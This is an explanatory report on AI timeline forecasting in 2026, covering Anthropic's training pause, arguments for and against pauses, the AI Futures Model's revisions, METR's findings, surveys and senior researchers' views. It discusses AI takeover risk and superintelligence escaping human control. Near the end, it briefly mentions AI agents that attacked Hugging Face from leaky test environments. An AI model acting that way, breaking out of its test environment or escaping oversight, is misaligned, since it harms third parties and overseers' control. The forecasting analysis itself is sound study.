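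These estimates are less independent than they look, because the waiting-period results all come from one model. That model also recently underestimated acceleration by a large margin. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, and even the most aggressive version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance. An error in this direction isn't a reason to assume that the real delays would be longer.

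Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler estimate. If it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and nothing improves during each 14-day wait, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström considers these assumptions generous, and Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days suggests that they are. In an earlier essay, Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading the new proposals, Häggström revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

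A gain of two or three days would make no difference to a plan that takes three years. But Anthropic said it delayed training to improve the next model's alignment and security, and the delay gave it at least six weeks for that work. The delay could be worth much more than the estimate suggests if the company can fix an important weakness in that time, but otherwise the next model will arrive a little later with the same weakness.

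Outsiders can't easily check which of these is happening. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was moving on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, since Amodei had made the statement so publicly. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

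The 14-day wait also lets Anthropic learn how to run a waiting period before a longer one becomes necessary. Lifland considers the wait much too short, but gives this as a reason to welcome it.

### Objections to delay

The most common objection is that rivals won't wait. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI companies can afford expensive precautions only while they have a lead. If the leading companies paused, the ones behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company called Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect its content.)

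A reader of StanislavKrym's post used numbers to make a similar argument. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic stops and somebody else simply takes its place, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

The result depends on whether a pause could persuade others to join. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping alone would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of leading to one.

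That is a high bar, but Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a less risky kind of pause. A leading company would stop its frontier training and move staff to alignment and products, then resume training if its rivals didn't follow. If the company lost only part of its lead in a failed attempt, and the chance of a good outcome fell from 80% to 75%, a 25% chance of persuading the others would be enough to justify trying.

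The company would still have to judge whether its rivals were really following, and might have to restart with a smaller lead. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing, or adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, but notes that nobody has yet settled how to do this.

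Competition with China makes the problem harder. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Westover replies that the United States is several months ahead, and that its real lead is even larger because much of China's progress builds on American work. If so, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat.

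However, a lead of several months doesn't allow a delay of several years. Lifland thinks that it would take many years to make the risk very small, and that the United States should therefore pause now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have proposed an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research. Because the two countries don't trust each other, the agreement would rely heavily on verification.

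Another response to competition is to go faster and use the lead for safety. According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep this option open. The most careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, work on making it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this is effectively the same as an openly aggressive race for dominance, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". The plan also has a timing problem. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If making the system safe takes two years, a six-month lead leaves the company 18 months short, unless the AI can do most of the safety work and people can trust the results.

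Some people fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on huge investments, and that investors who lost confidence might not come back. A pause could then become an "AI winter", in which progress comes only from gradual improvements in computer chips. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

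If that is right, a pause is also partly irreversible and loses some of the advantage that Arrow and Fisher identified. But KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a permanent stop very unlikely, because people won't forget about a technology that could benefit them so much. KatjaGrace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. wolajacy is probably right that investment would fall during a long pause, but it is much less clear why it wouldn't recover once people knew how to build the technology safely, since the expected profits would still be there.

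Carlsmith supports slowing AI development in principle but worries about how it would work in practice. Governments can track large numbers of chips much more easily than research on algorithms. If algorithms keep improving during a pause, any chips that escape the restrictions become more dangerous every year. Unused advances might also build up during the pause and all be put to use at once when it ends. An international body with the power to decide who may develop AI could concentrate power in a few hands. A badly designed slowdown could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

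These problems are good reasons to choose the form of a slowdown carefully, but they don't show that people can do without one. Carlsmith argues that if AI development turns out to need more time than competition allows, refusing to slow down amounts to saying that "our plan is to die".

Finally, even if Decker is right that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone within the next three years, that supports waiting only if the necessary preparations take less than three years. An agreement that took four years to negotiate, verify and enforce would already be too late if the critical date were three years away. The point of no return could also come well before anyone dies.

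## How forecasters turn milestones into dates

Whether a four-year agreement would come too late depends on the date people have in mind, and many take theirs from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people had predicted an AI takeover without working out what it would look like.

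The AI 2027 story was faster than its authors' median forecasts. The subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for the first AI that could replace a company's best programmers was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030.

A forecaster's most likely year is often earlier than the median, because AI can't arrive much sooner than expected but could arrive decades later. Several newspapers missed this when the AI Futures Project released a model predicting slower progress in December 2025. They compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, which made the delay look longer than it was, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

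### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the December model, which has three stages:

| Stage | Milestone at the end | Main data | Main guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated coder: a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code | METR's time horizons | The horizon an automated coder needs, and whether doublings get easier |
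| Research taste | Superhuman AI researcher | How quickly AI has passed through the human range on other skills | How much better the best researchers' choices are than the median researcher's |
| Takeoff | Superintelligence | Estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find | Whether AI's taste improves fast enough to compensate, and how far research skill carries over to other work |

For the first stage, the forecasters extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. They guess the task length an automated coder would have to handle, then find the date when the trend reaches it. They also allow for slower growth in chips and hiring, and for AI speeding up the research.

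Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, or about ten more doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the choice moves the date by almost three and a half years.

An even bigger uncertainty is whether each doubling will be easier than the last. An AI that beats people at tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so the forecasters expect the doublings to speed up at some point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Kwa, reports that this assumption alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

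The second stage is about research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment when chips are scarce. This stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher.

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the question is again whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. *AI 2027* assumed each doubling would take about 30% less time. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, but superintelligence can still arrive in the other 62% because companies keep adding chips.

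AI Futures Project acknowledges that data supports only some of its model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo doesn't trust the model very much on timelines, and trusts it even less on takeoff.

### Four revisions in nineteen months

The group has revised its forecasts four times since *AI 2027*, and it has also changed the milestone twice:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
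|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

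The superhuman coder in the first row is a harder target than the automated coder. It had to match a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. The December revision was therefore larger than it appears in the table. With Lifland's median settings, the model's date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

Very little of that five-year delay came from new evidence about AI. About two years came from assuming that AI helps less before it fully automates coding. The old model left out the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug made it exaggerate how much partly capable AI would speed up research. Another year came from including the chips that experiments need, and another from expecting companies to add chips and staff more slowly. New estimates for other settings, mostly about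 time horizons, added the last year.

The April revision responded more to events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's revised task set and added new models that had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

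By August, the group wanted a method that didn't depend on guessing the right time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

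Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The date moves a lot if the other inputs change:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Required uplift | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
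| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

These aren't extreme values. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR thinks the study's estimates were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An uplift of 4 comes from Anthropic's April staff survey. The full model gives somewhat earlier dates than the formula because it includes AI speeding up its own improvement.

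The third method extrapolates revenue. A leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date. The group found this encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same person chose the uncertain inputs for all three. AI Futures Project admits its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

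The August forecasts also covered a wide range. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### The November forecast

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR's figures give roughly the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues estimated. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is:

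1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance. A 1.7-fold speed-up also put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story.

The group then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in six ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
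| Extend the growth in how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in extra research speed from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

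Most of the first four methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. But they rely heavily on Anthropic's self-reported figures, which could make the dates too early. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements alone can cause an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main things people disagree about.

The February date is the least convincing. To get it, the forecasters kept only the simulations that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November and looked at what happened next. That works well if the model is sound and one of its less likely futures has come true. If the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may match METR's number for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because in most of the simulations kept in the first step, AI improved faster between May and November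 than it really did. The group looked for the cause of its error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland expected even an automated coder to take until 2030.

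A revision this large needs strong evidence, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. By the calculation above, AI would then account for a factor of about 1.24. In the spring, Todd estimated that factor at about 1.2, and the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings put takeoff about two years after AI reached that level. So if the low end of METR's range is right, takeoff would come around the end of 2028, and the August forecast would hardly need to change.

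Mowshowitz thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that much of this change should have come months ago, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

The evidence about what happens after full automation is weaker. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. A shortage of compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace.

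Davidson also points out that the report matters even if AI contributed little to the speedup. In that case, each unit of research effort must be producing more than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. Higher returns to research effort would make a later explosion more likely.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a version with eight to see whether the conclusions depended on all that detail. It leaves out time horizons and treats coding and research taste as one kind of work:

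dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do half of all the tasks, the same staff get twice as much done. The constants α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the earlier growth equation.

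In Kwa's model, the automated share of AI research follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% as effective compute grows, without ever reaching it. Kwa deliberately made this and other assumptions cautious. The median result was 99% automation in late 2032, with 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

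The model started from an assumption that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which means a labour uplift of 1.33 to 2. With the middle values for its settings, uplift should have reached about 2.3 by November. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic at that time was about ten, with a very wide range. A rough calculation shows how much the starting point matters. It keeps Kwa's other middle values, and assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year:

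| Labour uplift in November 2026 | Share of tasks AI can do | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 56% | Late 2031 |
| 3 | 67% | Early 2031 |
| 6 | 83% | Early 2030 |
| 10 | 90% | Mid-2029 |

The date in the first row is about a year earlier than Kwa's own result, partly because the calculation ignores the slower growth in compute that Kwa expects after 2029. The other dates may be too early for the same reason. But if the uplift really is ten, the share of tasks AI can do rose from about 38% to 90% in ten months, far faster than the model allows. If the share kept rising along the same curve at that speed, it would reach 99% around September 2027.

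The difference between 2032 and 2027 therefore depends much more on how much AI speeds up researchers today, and how fast that speedup is growing, than on the design of the two models.

The new data also poses a problem for the simple model. Kwa gave labour only 12% to 35% of the weight in research, and compute the rest. If AI labour caused all of the acceleration at Anthropic, it made algorithmic progress about 2.8 times as fast. That would take an uplift of about 19 at the top of Kwa's range, and more than 100 in the middle, which nobody reports. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or something other than AI labour caused much of the acceleration.

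Kwa would have liked to test the model on earlier years, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to test it on.

### Why surveys give dates around 2050

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

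The dates are two decades later than the AI Futures Project's, but the milestone is also much broader than a superhuman AI researcher. Wording can also change the dates a great deal. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. An AI that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap can't be a considered forecast of the time between the two milestones.

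Top-expert-dominating AI is a fairer comparison for the panel. It has to match the best experts, not just the top tenth of professionals, but in the AI Futures Model it only has to automate 95% of remote jobs. The panel's question covers every occupation, so a single difficult one could delay the date by years.

The panel also answered before METR's report. In April, Lifland expected an automated coder in mid-2030, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put Lifland's median time from full coding automation to superintelligence at about two years. That suggests a date of around 2032 for both superintelligence and the slightly easier top-expert-dominating AI. So Lifland and the panel were already at least 15 years apart when they had much the same public evidence.

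Some of the 15-year gap may come from the word "every", and some from panel members allowing for regulation or war, while the AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen without a slowdown. But most of the gap looks like a real disagreement about AI. The project expects an AI that can do research to become good at nearly everything else within a year or two. Someone who expects that to take decades could agree about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive and still answer 2050. The panel's medians also exclude anyone who thinks the milestone won't arrive this century, so the full disagreement is probably wider.

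A better way to separate definitions from beliefs is to have everyone assume the same milestone. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast. Because everyone assumed the same date, differences in their answers can't come from disagreement about when AI will match the researchers.

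### Who has been right so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
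| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months would have been a good guess. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

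AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. It tracks the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site has no named author, and five predictions is a very small sample. The contrast with Todd can be explained by how the predictions were chosen, since bold predictions are the ones that become famous and a collection of famous ones will therefore contain many overestimates.

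The AI Futures Project has also checked its own predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August the range was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Revenue had grown faster than in the story. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, had risen much more slowly than in the story. The best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the predicted 85%. In the story, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

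One of these grades depends on an error in a chart of time horizons that the group had published earlier. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that chart, but 104% of the pace implied by the group's forecasting model.

The average also hid a very weak result on the measure most important to the feedback loop. Second Thoughts objected that, by the group's own estimate, AI had sped up software research by only 17% as much as the group had predicted. Most of the 65% came from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The objection was strong at the time, but by November the group's estimate of AI's effect on research had gone from far behind the story to five months ahead of it. Such a large swing in nine months suggests that forecasters had little idea of the true value at either date.

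Forecasters have often reacted to the most recent events. In August 2025, Redwood Research's chief scientist, Greenblatt, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. He later found a big mistake in his expectations. He had thought AI's time horizon would be about four times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks, but the real factor seemed to be about 20, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

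Todd's results are a good reason to distrust anyone who has consistently expected slow progress on benchmarks, but they are much weaker evidence about who will be right in 2027. The questions weren't independent, because one fast trend in AI ability could make every cautious forecaster wrong on mathematics, coding and revenue at once. Todd says the main source of error was uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Someone who simply guessed that it would could look highly skilled on every question.

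The questions also didn't test what happens once AI does all the research, so a forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades.

Older forecasts have the same problem. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has said since 2001 that there is a 50% chance of this by 2028. AI Futures Project thinks both forecasts have held up well, but neither date has arrived, and the forecasts look good mainly because recent ones have moved towards them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who used a similar method, predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010.

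Checking forecasts sooner requires predictions about intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all but says the prediction would have been better with more precision and earlier milestones. The AI Futures Project publishes such milestones, and its latest forecast will be due for grading in about a year. The result may still be hard to interpret, because companies are unlikely to dismiss their human researchers just to show that they could manage without them. And if governments or companies slow AI development substantially in 2027, the forecast won't have been tested.

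## Where senior researchers disagree about timing

In the second half of 2026, many senior researchers said publicly how soon they expect AI to outgrow human control, or why they don't expect it to. Paul Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term.

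### The shortest forecasts

Christiano defended a gradual takeoff in his debates with Yudkowsky but now gives one of the shortest forecasts. He runs the Alignment Research Center. He previously led alignment at OpenAI and headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen.

In a November interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year at about 10%.

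The 10% estimate includes the possibility that companies slow down. If they go at full speed, he thinks the risk is significantly higher. So if a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think that a superintelligence built in the next year would have well over a 30% chance of taking over before the year ends. His estimate depends on pessimism about alignment as well as a short timeline, so someone could accept his dates without accepting the risk.

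Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports two developments that changed the board member's mind. OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The mathematical results show how good AI has become at problems where a computer can check the answer, but they are weaker evidence about other research. METR's finding is more relevant, though very uncertain.

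Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their algorithmic work. Fixing this could take six to 12 months. If superintelligence might be 12 months away, security work started today could take all the remaining time. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

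Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that in 2016 he might have given nearly the same description of how things could go wrong, but with different dates.

Others have moved in the same direction. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that he now thinks enormous changes may come within months rather than years, partly because of Christiano's interview. If nobody slows AI down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. He considers it unlikely but realistic that people will pass the point of no return in 2027.

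Christiano and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's report about Anthropic, and Häggström relies partly on Christiano, so their forecasts are not independent evidence. If METR's estimate is too high, the forecasts are all likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, is a commentator rather than a researcher, and his podcast carries advertising from companies that sell tools for AI agents. For a year and a half, he prominently argued that existing models could not automate most office work because they learn so poorly on the job, and he still believes this about current models. But he expects that within a year of a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8, AI will become generally capable in the way people are, because such a system could do the research needed to fix its successors' weaknesses.

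### What the authors of the September paper agreed to

Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, put their names to the paper by Chan and colleagues. So did Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

They agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible, that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that governments should prepare urgently. They didn't give a date or a probability for an explosion. They came closest in a note extending METR's trend, which projects that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028 if the length of task it can complete keeps doubling about every three months. They called this projection tentative, and an explosion wouldn't necessarily follow even if the projection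 proved correct.

Olson's news article made the claim sound stronger by writing that, according to the paper, AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. The paper says "could", and the article later explains that the authors think an explosion is far from certain.

Signing also doesn't mean the authors agree about timing. Tom Davidson, who signed, considers METR's findings only moderate evidence for an explosion. Clark's company, Anthropic, has predicted AGI by early 2027, a much bolder prediction than the paper's. The recommendations are for policymakers, so the authors who work at AI companies haven't committed their employers to anything, such as reporting how much research AI does or pausing if it becomes dangerous.

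### Forecasts of slower progress

Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil thinks the main question is whether better software alone could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo also thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

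Erdil's median of 2040 is far from the other man's forecast of 2027, but the two are closer when they estimate the chance of the same event, at roughly 20% and 50%. Both think either number is high enough that the world needs a serious plan, though Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. He takes the possibility of an explosion before 2030 quite seriously, which his median alone doesn't show.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls himself a moderate. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, gives no date and expects AI to help sustain the current rate of progress rather than make it explode ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). He has three reasons:

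- The research that AI can automate is too narrow to outweigh the exponentially rising cost of better models.
- Each extra agent working in parallel adds less than the one before.
- Building a strong model depends heavily on resources and company politics, which AI can do little about.

Lambert expects AI to make designing and testing experiments ten times as fast soon. He doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses or building intuition, because people still have to understand the results and discuss them with colleagues. He also warns against mistaking a one-time increase in the number of agents for self-improvement. A company that puts thousands of agents on a problem will get results sooner, but its next model won't necessarily be better at research.

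In his essay, Lambert attributes some of the worry at AI companies to a competitive and anxious culture in San Francisco that he thinks amplifies every concern. He also recalls warnings from 2023 and 2024 that didn't come true on schedule. This may explain how alarm spreads, but the concerns could still be right, and Lambert concedes that the companies may have seen frightening breakthroughs that they haven't made public. He wrote the essay in September, before METR's report on Anthropic.

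Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the essay, expects those who predict an explosion within a few years to be "directionally correct" compared with almost everyone else but "factually wrong". He thinks superintelligence won't arrive within eight years, or before about late 2034, but change will be so fast that it will feel as though they were right.

Lambert also lists forecasts from three AI researchers who appeared on Patel's podcast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra summarised their answers for him, so some nuance may be missing. The times run from the date of the interview:

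| | AI does a month of general office work | AI makes AI researchers 10 times as productive | AI beats top experts at all computer-based work |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder | About 1 year, with uneven abilities | About 2 years | 3–4 years |
| Beren Millidge | About 3 years | Finds Schulman's estimate plausible | About 5 years in areas AI companies focus on |
| Charlie O'Neill | 1–2 years | 5–10 years | 5–10 years |

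O'Neill expects AI to do ordinary office work years before it makes researchers ten times as productive, because the hard part of research is absorbing information and deciding what to try next. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. The order matters a great deal for how much warning people get, since AI would transform offices long before the feedback loop becomes strong if O'Neill is right, but the loop could speed up while most workplaces look much as they do now if Chan and colleagues are.

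The estimates in the middle column also depend heavily on definitions. Cotra estimated in November that researchers at Anthropic were already about ten times as fast with AI. Schulman thought this was two years away, and O'Neill at least five. Some of them may be wrong, but they are probably measuring different things. Cotra's figure is about labour, not the number of discoveries.

### The sceptics

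Narayanan says he isn't an AI sceptic, and in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he compares AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that it will change the economy through the same slow process of invention, product development and adoption as electricity did. He thinks this will hold unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Even then, he doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly.

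Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned readers not to adopt their view merely out of disappointment with GPT-5. Their argument doesn't depend on models improving slowly, so the rapid improvement since then doesn't refute it either. They plan to publish a book about the idea in 2027.

Anthropic reported that the share of its research work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. Chan and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of rapid automation. Narayanan replied in September that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating the whole research process, and that automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He expects no sudden change even as the share approaches 100%.

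One of Narayanan's reasons is what he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive, yet by most measures science as a whole has slowed down. AI could make this worse, because people who use the same few models may end up with the same ideas. The paradox is a good reason to be careful with measures of output such as lines of code. However, Narayanan also says that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so it would be hard to use any measurement to prove him wrong in time to matter.

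Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagrees with them about the danger of AI. Formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, he now runs AMI Labs, which is developing "world models", systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end, and his company will benefit if he is right.

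Yann LeCun said the agents that attacked Hugging Face did exactly what OpenAI had asked, in "leaky and horribly designed" test environments (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he said AI advances gradually across many fields, so a single system can't suddenly appear and dominate humanity, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

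LeCun points to things AI still can't do. A teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a job without training for it. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report on the same visit, quotes him on both points.

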